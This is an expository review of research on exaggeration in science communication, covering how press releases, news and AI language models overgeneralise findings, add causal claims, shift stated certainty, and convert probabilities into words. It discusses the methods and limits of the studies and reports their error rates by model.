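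In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked new annotators to label the causal claim and certainty of each finding in about 800 SPICED pairs, and to say which finding in each pair was more general. The pairs matched closely but were not nearly identical. In one pair, the paper reports with confidence that fathers' conversations with adolescents about weight are associated with dieting and unhealthy weight control. The news version warns that parents who talk to "kids" about their weight could cause eating disorders. The word "could" makes the news version sound less certain, so it would seem more cautious than the paper if only certainty were measured, even though it makes a causal claim about more people.

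The annotators' labels for causality differed between paper and report in 54% of pairs, and their labels for certainty differed in 60%. These rates include changes that did not exaggerate the finding. Only 14% of news sentences and 12% of tweets turned a correlation, or an explicit statement that there was no relation, into a causal claim. Certainty rose in 33% of pairs, so it must have fallen in about 27%. Changes in generality had a clearer direction, especially on Twitter, where 67% of tweets were more general than the paper's sentence and 17% were more specific. In the news, 43% of sentences were more general and 29% were more specific.

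### What coders could agree on

These percentages depend on the coders' judgements. Researchers often measure agreement between two coders with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if they agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.88 in the first Sumner study and 0.97 in the one on journals. In the study by Wührl and colleagues, it was about 0.2 for each of causality, certainty and generality. The SPICED ratings scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha, after the team had discarded the least reliable annotators and replaced outlying ratings where opinions differed most.

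The difference between 0.88 and 0.2 probably comes more from the tasks than from the people. The coders in the Sumner studies followed a long written protocol, had the full documents, and sorted claims largely by their verbs. Wührl and colleagues recruited people online, who each labelled about a dozen items without seeing the rest of the paper or article. "Can increase" is easy to tell from "is associated with", but whether a sentence is "somewhat certain" or "certain" is partly subjective.

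Low agreement on labels can also make a claim appear to have changed when it hasn't. If 20% of the final causality labels were wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other three labels, two sentences making the same causal claim would receive different labels about 35% of the time. Some of the 54% probably comes from such errors. When Wührl and colleagues used a trained model to label 35,150 further pairs from papers and news, the vast majority kept the same causal relation, though the model also made many errors.

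Coders can agree closely on a distinction that readers don't notice. Bratton and colleagues describe an experiment in which readers did not consistently distinguish "might increase", "linked to" and "associated with". When researchers stopped counting changes among these phrases, the exaggeration rates fell, but the link between releases and news remained. *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases* (2026) applies a simplified version of the coding to 61 university releases about a brain disease found in athletes. It still scores "conditional" wording above "associative" wording.

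There is no single human error rate to compare AI with. Belem and colleagues, who had language models rewrite SPICED sentences, write that "around 30%" of findings are inflated in the media, citing Brechman and colleagues, the 2016 Sumner study and Wührl and colleagues. That percentage combines results about different things. It fits the 33% that Wührl and colleagues report for certainty, but Brechman and colleagues found no clear trend towards stronger claims in the news. The Sumner study measured inflated advice and causal claims, with rates from 21% to 38% depending on whether one counts press releases or news stories.

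### Exaggeration that starts in the paper

All the rates above use the paper as the baseline, so they don't count any overstatement in the paper itself. Medical researchers call one form of this "spin", meaning wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (2012) concluded that the favourable slant of press releases and news probably came from spin in the papers' abstracts. As Sumner and colleagues point out, that study found only four cases in which the news contained spin and the abstract didn't.

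Recent counts suggest that spin is still common, at least in the fields that researchers have checked. *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts of Allergy and Immunology Randomized Controlled Trials With Nonsignificant Outcomes* (2025) found it in 35 of 66 reports (53%) of trials without a statistically significant result. The temptation to spin is greatest in such trials, so the figure does not apply to trials in general. *Systematic reviews on tranexamic acid in shoulder arthroplasty frequently exhibit reporting bias* (2026) found spin in 12 of 15 abstracts, a very small sample from one narrow area of surgery.

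Scientists can also overstate their findings without wanting to impress anyone. In *Generalization bias in science*, Peters, Krauss and Braganza argue that scientists generalise from their samples automatically, often without noticing that they lack the evidence to do so. If so, scientists asked to approve a press release won't catch the overstatement, because the broad claim will seem correct to them.

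A faithful summary repeats any overstatement in its source. Suppose 30 of 100 abstracts overstate their findings, and press officers copy those 30 accurately but exaggerate 14 of the other 70. The public would receive 44 overstated claims, but comparing the press releases with the papers would detect only the 14 that press officers introduced. The same comparison would detect no exaggeration by an AI system that copied every abstract perfectly, although the system would still repeat 30 overstated claims.

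## When AI summaries widen findings or make them causal

Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries with the original scientific papers, much as the Cardiff researchers had done with press releases. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten language models and checked whether the conclusions were broader than those in the original texts. They chose the first four models in January 2024 and tested six newer ones in March 2025. All ten are now outdated, so the rates they found describe those models and not AI summaries in general.

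### Ten models, 200 abstracts and 100 articles

The models summarised 200 abstracts, half from four leading medical journals, such as The Lancet, and half from four general science journals, such as Nature. Some models also summarised 100 full-length medical articles. Two researchers coded the originals and the summaries. A third, who didn't know which texts were summaries, coded 100 of them as a check, and agreement was high (a kappa of 0.79 to 0.95).

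The coders looked for three changes. A summary could turn a statement about particular people, or a stated number of them, into a generic statement, such as "parental warmth is protective". It could put a result in the present tense when the original used the past tense to describe what happened in one sample. Or it could turn a description, such as "OCD patients benefit from CBT" (a talking therapy), into a recommendation that doctors offer CBT. Any text with at least one generic statement, present-tense result or recommendation counted as having a "generalised conclusion".

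The table shows what the six newer models did with the 100 medical abstracts when the prompt simply asked for a summary. Twenty of the original abstracts had a generalised conclusion.

| Model (tested March 2025) | Summaries with a generalised conclusion | Broader than the abstract | Narrower than the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 71 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 48 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 29 | 3 |
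| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | 26 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | 22 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 14 | 3 |

The paper's best-known result is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. These are net figures, the percentage of broader summaries minus the percentage of narrower ones. DeepSeek's 26%, for example, is 29% minus 3%. The range covers three prompts, and the 73% came from LLaMA 3.3 with a prompt that told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

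The percentages understate some models' tendency to widen claims. Since 20 abstracts already had a generalised conclusion, only 80 could become broader by this measure. Of those, LLaMA 3.3 widened 71 (89%), ChatGPT-4o 48 (60%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14 (18%).

The choice of source matters as much as the choice of model. In the general science journals, 88 of the 100 abstracts already had a generalised conclusion. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the older models, raised the number of generalised conclusions from 20 to 50 for the medical abstracts but only from 88 to 91 for the general science ones. A test that used only the general science journals would have made GPT-4 Turbo look almost perfectly faithful.

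Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. This reason is convincing for Claude 2, whose summaries had 19 generalised conclusions compared with 20 in the abstracts. It is less convincing for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had 40 and a p-value of 0.064. ChatGPT-4.5 had 41, one more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a p-value of 0.047, and the paper counts it among the models that overgeneralised. Neither p-value meets the threshold of 0.025 that the paper's methods section sets for this analysis.

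The paper also concludes that newer models tended to do worse. On the medical abstracts, the number of generalised conclusions rose from 51 to 89 between LLaMA versions, and from 19 to 31 to 40 across Claude versions. For the GPT models, it rose from 34 to 50 to 65, then fell to 41.

For the 100 full-length articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the AI summaries with summaries by human experts from NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain a generalised conclusion. The AI summaries were significantly more likely to contain one, with an odds ratio of 6.72 against the articles and 4.85 against the experts' summaries. The second figure combines models with very different results, such as GPT-4 Turbo, with an odds ratio of about 2, and DeepSeek, with about 29.

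That comparison left out Claude models, the family that had stayed closest to the abstracts. The human summaries also set an unusually high standard, because experts wrote them for other experts and, as Peters and Chin-Yee point out, had less reason to exaggerate than press offices do. The result shows that three AI systems from 2024 and 2025 did worse than careful specialists, but it doesn't show that AI does worse than people in general.

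### One summary against its source

One of the abstracts reported a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The table compares its conclusion with the summary by LLaMA 3.3.

| Part of the claim | Abstract | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Youths with type 2 diabetes | The same |
| Dose | 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | Missing |
| Comparison | "superior to placebo" | "effective" |
| Time frame | 26 weeks | Missing |
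| Other treatment | With or without metformin or basal insulin | Missing |
| Body mass index | No effect | Missing |
| Safety | Not in the conclusion | "safe" |

The abstract's conclusion would still be true if dulaglutide stopped working after a year, or if an existing drug worked better. The summary's claim that dulaglutide is an "effective and safe treatment option" would be false in the first case and doubtful in the second. "Safe" is also an added claim, and by the conjunction rule, adding a claim can't make a sentence more probable.

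DeepSeek's summary of an abstract on weight-loss surgery counts as the same error. The abstract said that, among adults with obesity, surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers than no surgery. DeepSeek kept the population, comparison and outcome, but wrote that the study concluded surgery "is associated" with fewer of these cancers. Hardly any reader would draw different conclusions from the two versions.

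The paper's figures suggest that most of the overgeneralised summaries were classed that way because of a change in tense. For the four older models, the paper breaks these summaries down by type of change, and for every model and prompt the total equals the number that moved from the past to the present tense. This is almost inevitable, because a generic is by definition in the present tense. The rates for the newer models use the same definitions, so they count summaries that lost a dose and a time limit together with summaries that changed "was" to "is".

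Changing a finding from past to present tense can change what it is about. Another abstract reported that coffee "did not result in significantly more" irregular heartbeats. That describes what happened in one trial, and anyone who trusts the trial's records can be almost certain of it. The present-tense version, that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, is an inference about coffee drinkers in general, and it could be wrong even if the records are perfect. If a summary applies a researcher's near-certainty about the trial to coffee drinkers in general, the proposition has drifted.

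Turning a finding into a recommendation changes the proposition most, because whether doctors should use a treatment also depends on its cost, its side effects and the alternatives. It may be very probable that a treatment works and also very probable that doctors should avoid it. Summaries rarely made this change. With the simplest prompt, each older model made it in 3 to 6 of 200 summaries. The change could also be slight, as when Claude 3.5 Sonnet summarised an abstract "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" by writing that doctors should consider the diet.

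### Is a broader sentence a wrong one?

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that Peters and Chin-Yee treat every broader sentence as an error and have no way to tell exaggeration from reasonable inference. Abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper, and scientists routinely go further in their discussion sections. He argues that readers expect a summary to explain what a finding means, so some widening is part of summarizing. On this view, the study measures how closely a summary follows its source's wording but provides little evidence about whether the summary misleads anyone.

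Peters and Chin-Yee concede that broad claims are a normal part of science when the evidence supports them, and that people reasonably want to know what a result means for them now. But someone who asks only for a summary has not asked for further inferences. The scientists whose study is being summarized may also have kept their conclusion narrow because they lacked the evidence for a broader one.

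Two of their results weaken Grawitch's argument. The models widened conclusions relative to full articles as well as abstracts, so cautious abstracts can't be the whole explanation. And the Journal Watch experts, who wrote for doctors who wanted usable information, did not widen the conclusions significantly, so a summary can evidently be useful without doing so. Grawitch is right, though, that the rates don't measure how many of the broader sentences were false, and the match with changes of tense strengthens his case.

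Even a true broader sentence misreports the scientists if it keeps their "very likely", because they gave that judgement only for the narrower conclusion.

### How people and models interpret generics

The effect of these wording changes also depends on how readers interpret them. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested this with 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine. Each conclusion had three versions: a bare generic such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", a past-tense version, and a hedged one with "might" or "the study suggests that". The participants were 192 laypeople with at most an undergraduate degree and 240 people with a higher degree, mainly psychologists and biomedical researchers. They rated how credible each conclusion was and how widely it applied, the latter on a five-point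 scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people".

The team put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, both released in 2025, and treated 50 responses from each as if they came from 50 participants.

Across all groups, readers rated the past-tense versions 0.36 points lower than the generics for how widely they applied, and the hedged versions 0.30 points lower. So changing "was" to "is" modestly broadens the claim readers take away. Readers also found the past-tense versions slightly more credible than the generics, which suggests that writers can avoid generics without losing readers' trust.

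The groups differed more when they rated the generics alone. The table gives each group's ratings relative to those of laypeople.

| Group | How widely the claim applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

On the first scale, DeepSeek's ratings were about one point higher than those of the biomedical researchers. A scientist who writes a generic claim may therefore mean it more narrowly than a layperson would understand it, and much more narrowly than a model's rating would suggest.

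Using the past tense only partly solves this problem. Laypeople rated past-tense claims as more widely applicable than the psychologists did, and changing a claim from the generic to the past-tense version lowered the psychologists' ratings by about half a point more than laypeople's.

At the end, everyone was asked to choose the best wording for a statistically significant finding with a medium-sized effect. Of the people who made a choice, 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and 6% preferred the bare generic. Several dismissed "might" as too vague to be informative. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 52% of its responses, and one of its explanations was that hedging "can dilute the message". DeepSeek chose the bare generic in only 4%, so the preference isn't common to all language models.

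These results don't show why models write generics in summaries. The models rated isolated sentences rather than writing summaries, and Peters and colleagues describe their findings as correlational. A high rating may also be correct. DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing other research, and for drugs as thoroughly studied as statins, a broad claim may be reasonable. The scale also didn't distinguish how broad a sentence sounded from how broadly the rater believed the finding held.

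### From "associated with" to "causes"

Peters and Chin-Yee's three categories do not include a change from correlation to cause, although one of their examples contains one. An abstract about women who had had diabetes during pregnancy said that each additional healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk" of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". This turns an association among these women into an effect of their choices. The paper lists the example as a change from past to present tense, but the causal change matters more, and the summary could have used the present tense without it by writing "is associated with".

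The abstract's sentence means that women with more of the healthy factors developed diabetes less often, while the summary's sentence means that a woman who changes her habits will lower her risk. The first could be true without the second if, for example, richer women had healthier habits and were less likely to get diabetes for other reasons.

The difference between an association and a cause can matter for health, as with hormone therapy after the menopause. The news site Silicon Canals recounts that a long-running study of nurses linked oestrogen therapy to a lower risk of heart disease, but randomised trials later found the opposite, with benefits only for younger women. Changing "was associated with a lower risk" to "lowers the risk" would have turned a true description of the nurses into a claim that proved false for most women.

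A hedge can survive this change and end up on a much less probable claim. University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License*, a web page on overstated research, gives an example in which undergraduates who used social media more had slightly higher anxiety scores. The overstated version says that social media use "causes increased anxiety". Suppose a researcher is 95% confident that heavier users are more anxious among students generally. If they are, she thinks there is a 40% chance that social media use causes anxiety, since anxious students may simply spend more time online. If they aren't, she still allows a 10% chance, because something else could be hiding the effect. The law of total probability gives:

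P(social media causes anxiety) = 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.385

A researcher could fairly write that heavier social media users are "very likely" more anxious, even if she thinks social media use probably doesn't cause anxiety. An AI summary that says social media use "very likely causes" anxiety keeps her hedge but applies it to the causal claim she doubts.

Weaker hedges change meaning in the same way. In "may be associated with", the doubt is about whether the pattern exists, while in "may cause" it is about whether one thing produces the other. A reader of the second version could easily think the researchers had tested for a cause and found tentative evidence, when their study could not have tested for one.

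### Causal wording in 194,631 articles

The Pennsylvania researchers behind that web page, Isch, Dörr and colleagues, published a study of causal wording in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026. It covers 194,631 cross-sectional articles in the social sciences from 1980 to 2024. Such studies observe people at one point in time and usually can't show what causes what. Yet an average of 46% of the articles used causal language in their titles or abstracts, according to the study's abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026). The annual rate rose from 20% in 2000 to 60% in 2024.

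The classifier was a language model trained on labels from GPT-4o. Silicon Canals reports that GPT-4o tended to miss some causal language when the team checked it against experts, so the true rate could be slightly higher. But two of the researchers read a sample of articles from prestigious journals and found that only 68% were strictly cross-sectional. Some of the others may have had better grounds for causal claims.

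The team also tested how readers interpret such wording. They recruited 1,105 American adults with at least a bachelor's degree and gave each person one of 28 real abstracts. One group read the original, with its causal wording, and a second read a version that described only associations. A third read the original with a note that the study could not establish causes on its own, and a fourth received both that note and feedback on the problems with the wording, labelled as coming from an AI. A fifth, exploratory group stated their beliefs about the topic before and after reading. Participants then summarised the study in their own words. The team gave the same four versions to GPT-4.1, a model from 2025.

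| Version of the abstract | Readers' summaries with a causal claim | GPT-4.1's summaries with a causal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with causal wording | 71.3% | 99.3% |
| Original and note | 64.2% | 41.7% |
| Original, note and feedback | 59.4% | 30.3% |
| Associations only | 49.6% | 89.8% |

In the first three rows, a summary could repeat a causal claim from the abstract. The abstracts in the last row made no causal claim, so the readers and GPT-4.1 must have added one. Half the readers did, and GPT-4.1 did nine times out of ten. Isch and colleagues warn that the two experiments address different questions and cannot be used to rank people against machines. Software judged which summaries were causal, so some of the 89.8% may be misclassified.

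The note worked far better on GPT-4.1 than on people. It made readers less inclined to agree that the study provided causal evidence, though on average they still agreed. It did not significantly change the summaries they wrote. Rewriting the abstract had a larger effect on those summaries, presumably because people reuse the words in front of them.

It matters whether an AI summary turns an association into a cause, even though half of readers do so on their own. The share of readers who wrote a causal summary was about 22 percentage points higher with causal wording than without it. Scientists also make this inference. *Hedges, mottes, and baileys* cites research in which at least half of reviewers thought that "associate", "link" and "predict" suggested a causal link.

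It is less clear that the wording changed what people believed about the world. The researchers asked people whether changing one thing would change the other, and the answers did not differ significantly between versions. Reading an abstract also barely changed the exploratory group's beliefs. Causal wording may therefore spread false descriptions of a study more than it changes beliefs about social media or anxiety.

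### Results for later models

Isch and colleagues also had GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek Chat-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarise 100 articles each. When prompted for plain language or for the study's real-world significance, every model made unhedged causal claims more often than the abstracts did. Prompting for caution lowered the average rate of these claims to 5.0%. Giving a model the full text instead of only the abstract made no detectable difference, so a lack of information alone does not explain the missing caution.

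The wording of the source also mattered in an earlier test. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote correlational headlines for 85.7% of abstracts with correlational cues and 71.7% of abstracts with causal cues.

Nobody appears to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's test on models released in 2026. Grawitch tried the test's three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's paper with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not reliably see the same generalisations. He calls this anecdotal, and a test on one paper can't show much about how often a model makes an error.

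The closest recent evidence concerns longer reports that combine many sources. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, looked for conclusions that have some support but are stronger or broader than the cited documents warrant. For each conclusion, one AI agent searched those documents for support and another for contradictions and limits. A language model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no problem) to 5. The table shows the results for the largest of four sets of questions, which yielded more than 400 conclusions per system.

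| System (October 2026) | Score of 3 or more | Score of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

Singha Roy and colleagues regard a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. By that standard, even the best system overstated more than a quarter of its conclusions. The GPT models did better than Claude, which reversed the usual order in 2025, but weighing many documents is a different task from shortening one. The skeptical agent searched every document a report cited, so a conclusion could be marked down for a limitation in a source cited for something else. There were no human-written reports for comparison, so the scores can't show whether people would have done better.

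*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports a more favourable result for models answering questions about papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no distortions or inventions in 75 answers each, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash made 2 and GPT-5 Nano made 7. Even with none in 75 answers, the true rate could be as high as about 4%. A specific question also gives a model less room to widen a claim than a request for a summary does. In 68 of its 75 answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro left out something the experts had included. Many of those omissions may have been trivial, but a missing dose, time limit or comparison group would also have counted as an omission, not a distortion.

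## When AI rewriting changes how certain a claim sounds

A summary can keep a finding's population, time frame and causal wording but misstate how sure the original writer was. In one chest X-ray report, a radiologist described more empty space than usual behind the breastbone and listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as one of several possible explanations. When Belem and colleagues asked a small language model, Qwen3 8B, to paraphrase the sentence, it attributed the space to COPD without the hedge. They warn that a doctor who relied on the paraphrase could start treating COPD too early.

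The radiologist made two claims, one about what the image shows and one about the cause. Suppose she is 95% sure that the space is enlarged and, if it is, 40% sure that COPD is the cause. The probability that COPD has enlarged the space is then 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. The paraphrase states the cause as firmly as the observation, although she thinks COPD is probably not the cause. It also leaves out the other possible causes, so readers can't tell that any still had to be ruled out.

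### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem and colleagues subtract the certainty of each original from that of its rewrite. Their measure, certainty distortion, is the share of rewrites for which the difference is not zero. It includes both rewrites that sound more certain than the original and those that sound less certain, which can be reported separately, but it doesn't measure the size of the change.

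A sentence's certainty can't be measured directly, and older classifiers that score one sentence at a time are too coarse. One of them scored a sentence in which findings "suggested" something at 0.997 and a version with "strongly support" at 0.999. Belem and colleagues therefore used an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' output, to compare how certain the two texts sounded. They labeled the texts "Text A" and "Text B" without indicating which was the original. The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, returned one of five answers, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B".

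The judge compared each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because a model's answer can depend on which text comes first. If both answers favoured the same text but differed in strength, the weaker answer counted. If they favoured different texts, the pair counted as unchanged. For the scientific sentences, the two answers conflicted in 7% to 18% of pairs, depending on the model and the task.

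An early version of the judge recognised 99 of 100 deliberately weakened sentences and 91 of 100 deliberately strengthened ones. But it also found a difference in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain. If the final version raises false alarms at a similar rate, the lowest rates in the study could be mostly false alarms.

Belem and colleagues also compared the judge with 129 human annotators, who rated 240 pairs on the same five-point scale. The annotators agreed only weakly with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25. The team measured how closely the judge and the annotators each matched the average opinion using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings put the pairs in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. The judge's correlation was 0.47, and the average annotator's was 0.34. The judge is therefore a better guide to how people in general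 read a sentence than one randomly chosen person, though that is a modest standard when people disagree so much.

### Results for single sentences

Five models paraphrased 397 scientific findings from SPICED, the dataset of matched sentences from papers and news, and separately rewrote them as a New York Times journalist would. They also paraphrased and simplified 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen for their uncertain wording. The table shows how often rewriting changed a sentence's certainty in either direction.

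| Model | Finding, paraphrased | Finding, as news | X-ray sentence, paraphrased | X-ray sentence, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, for both kinds of text. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama each raised and lowered it about equally often in the scientific findings. In the X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4 nano raised it three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama lowered it more often than it raised it. The same Llama model had widened more conclusions than any other model in Peters and Chin-Yee's test. A model can evidently make claims broader without tending to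 make them sound surer, so the two errors need separate tests.

Part of the upward tendency could arise because a heavily hedged sentence can hardly become less certain. Belem and colleagues checked this by comparing the least certain quarter of the scientific findings with the most certain quarter. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50–75% of the least certain findings but lowered the certainty of only 20–50% of the most certain ones. If this limit were the whole explanation, the two ranges should have been similar.

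Most of the changes were slight. Counting only the changes that the judge rated as clear lowers the rates for news rewriting from 44–75% to 4–16%, although four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. One of the older classifiers gave rates of 29–42% for the same rewrites. The study's headline figure of "up to 75%" therefore means that this judge rated three-quarters of one model's news sentences as at least slightly more or less certain than the originals, not that three-quarters were seriously misleading.

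Some rewrites changed the claim itself as well as how certain it sounded. In one source sentence, three in four participants "perceived" alcohol advertisements to breach a rule in an advertising code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that they "identified" the advertisements as violating the code. "Identified" implies that the breaches were real, so a finding about opinions became a finding about advertisements. In another source, a property of channels in cells "is correlated with" how they activate. Gemini wrote in its news version that the property "directly dictates" how they open and close. The judge is asked only which text presents its main finding more confidently, so a lost hedge and a changed claim can receive the same score, and the published rates combine the two.

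### Comparisons with journalists and larger models

SPICED also contains the sentences journalists wrote about these findings. The same judge found a change of certainty in 23.9% of them, about half the rate of the best model in the table. Belem and colleagues don't regard this as a controlled comparison. The journalists were not following an instruction to rewrite a single sentence, and they may have had more context, other editorial aims and different conventions.

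When Wührl and colleagues had people label the certainty of matched sentences from the same dataset, the labels differed in 60% of pairs. The human rate therefore depends heavily on who or what does the judging, so the 23.9% figure is meaningful only when compared with other figures from the same judge.

The team also tested larger models from three companies on the task with the higher average rate for each kind of text, which was news rewriting for the findings and paraphrasing for the X-ray sentences. The table shows the results for news rewriting.

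| Model | Certainty changed | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3% | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.5% | 15.1% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

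When asked to write as journalists, larger Claude models changed certainty less often than smaller ones, mainly because they raised it less often. GPT-5.4 changed it about as often as its smallest version did, but lowered it twice as often as it raised it. In X-ray paraphrases, larger models were not consistently better, and GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of 19.0% of sentences, raising it in 16.2%. No single correction would fix GPT-5.4 on both tasks, because it usually understated certainty in the first and overstated it in the second.

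The judge model belongs to the GPT family, which did best, so it might have been biased towards other GPT models. The older classifier ranked the GPT models in the same order, which makes this less likely. The team ran its experiments between March and May 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

### Rewriting a rewrite

A claim often passes through several versions, for instance from a paper to an abstract, a press release and a news story. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model repeatedly paraphrase its own output, producing five versions, and compared each with the original.

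For the scientific findings, most of the change came with the first paraphrase, and the rates then levelled off. For the X-ray sentences, certainty kept rising with further paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised it in 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. The share with lowered certainty barely changed, and it stayed under 15% for every model except Llama.

One chain of rewrites began with "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs). A later version said they "may be present", and a still later one said they "are present". In another chain, an opacity that "could represent an early pneumonia" became infiltrates "suggested by" the image, then infiltration "evidenced by" it. Someone who compared each version only with the one before might accept every step. The second chain also dropped the possible diagnosis of pneumonia, because an infiltrate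 is an abnormality on the image that may or may not be pneumonia.

With Claude, 40% of sentences sounded more certain after five rounds of paraphrasing. If every paraphrase had an independent 20% chance of permanently raising a sentence's certainty, the figure would be 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%. One likely reason for the difference is that the risk varies between sentences. "The right lung is clear", for example, has no hedge to remove.

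The X-ray reports contained about three times as many hedging expressions per 100 words as the scientific findings (4.84 compared with 1.54), so repeated paraphrasing had more of them to remove. Belem and colleagues offer this as one possible reason for the difference between the two kinds of text but don't claim to have established it. They also found no studies of certainty in which people repeatedly did the same rewriting task, so it is unknown whether people would do better.

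### Whole abstracts and reports

People usually ask for summaries of texts longer than a sentence, so the team had the five models paraphrase 500 academic abstracts and summarise each in one sentence. The models also paraphrased and simplified the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports, each with at least one uncertain sentence. The judge matched the claims in each original to those in its rewrite, then compared how certain the two claims in each pair sounded.

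The rates were much lower, at 15–25% of claims in the abstracts and 2–5% of sentences in the X-ray reports. In the abstracts, however, the upward tendency was stronger than before, with certainty rising 3 to 11 times as often as it fell, depending on the model. In the X-ray reports, the ratio ranged from 0.9 to 4.6.

These results are less reliable than those for single sentences, because no independent annotators checked the judge's work on whole documents. The team tested the medical version on 160 constructed pairs, but had already used those pairs to refine the judge's instructions. The abstract version had no such test. The rates also cover only claims that appear in both texts. If a one-sentence summary keeps an abstract's boldest claim and omits the doubts about it, those doubts aren't counted as separate claims.

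These rates are lower than the single-sentence rates partly because the team made sure that half the sentences in the X-ray sample had uncertain wording, whereas most sentences in a full findings section are plain descriptions. The percentages are per claim, so the share of summaries with at least one change could be considerably higher.

### Turning numbers into words

A summary can also change a claim's strength by replacing a number with a phrase, as when "a 70% chance" becomes "likely". Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, whose nine models chose phrases for simulated forecasts, measured two separate qualities. Consistency is how often a model gives the same phrase when it sees the same input again. Calibration, as they use the word, is how well the order of a model's phrases follows the order of the numbers:

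Calibration score = share of pairs in the right order × log(phrases used) / log(7)

A pair here is two forecasts that received different phrases, and it is in the right order if the higher number received the stronger phrase. The second factor lowers the score of a model that uses only a few of the seven phrases. A model that used only three phrases, but always put them in the right order, would score 0.56.

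| Model | Likelihood: calibration | Likelihood: consistency | Uncertainty: calibration | Uncertainty: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
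| Gemma 3 4B | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

DeepSeek-R1 7B nearly always gave the same phrase for likelihood when asked again, but its phrases matched the numbers less closely than any other model's. Getting the same answer twice would therefore give a user false reassurance.

GPT-5.4 did very well on likelihood. It assigned exactly one phrase to each level of probability, and its choices differed from the phrases' published reference values by only 8 percentage points on average. For most of the other models, the average error was 24 to 41 points. Each of the nine models overstated the likelihood on average, GPT-5.4 by only about one point.

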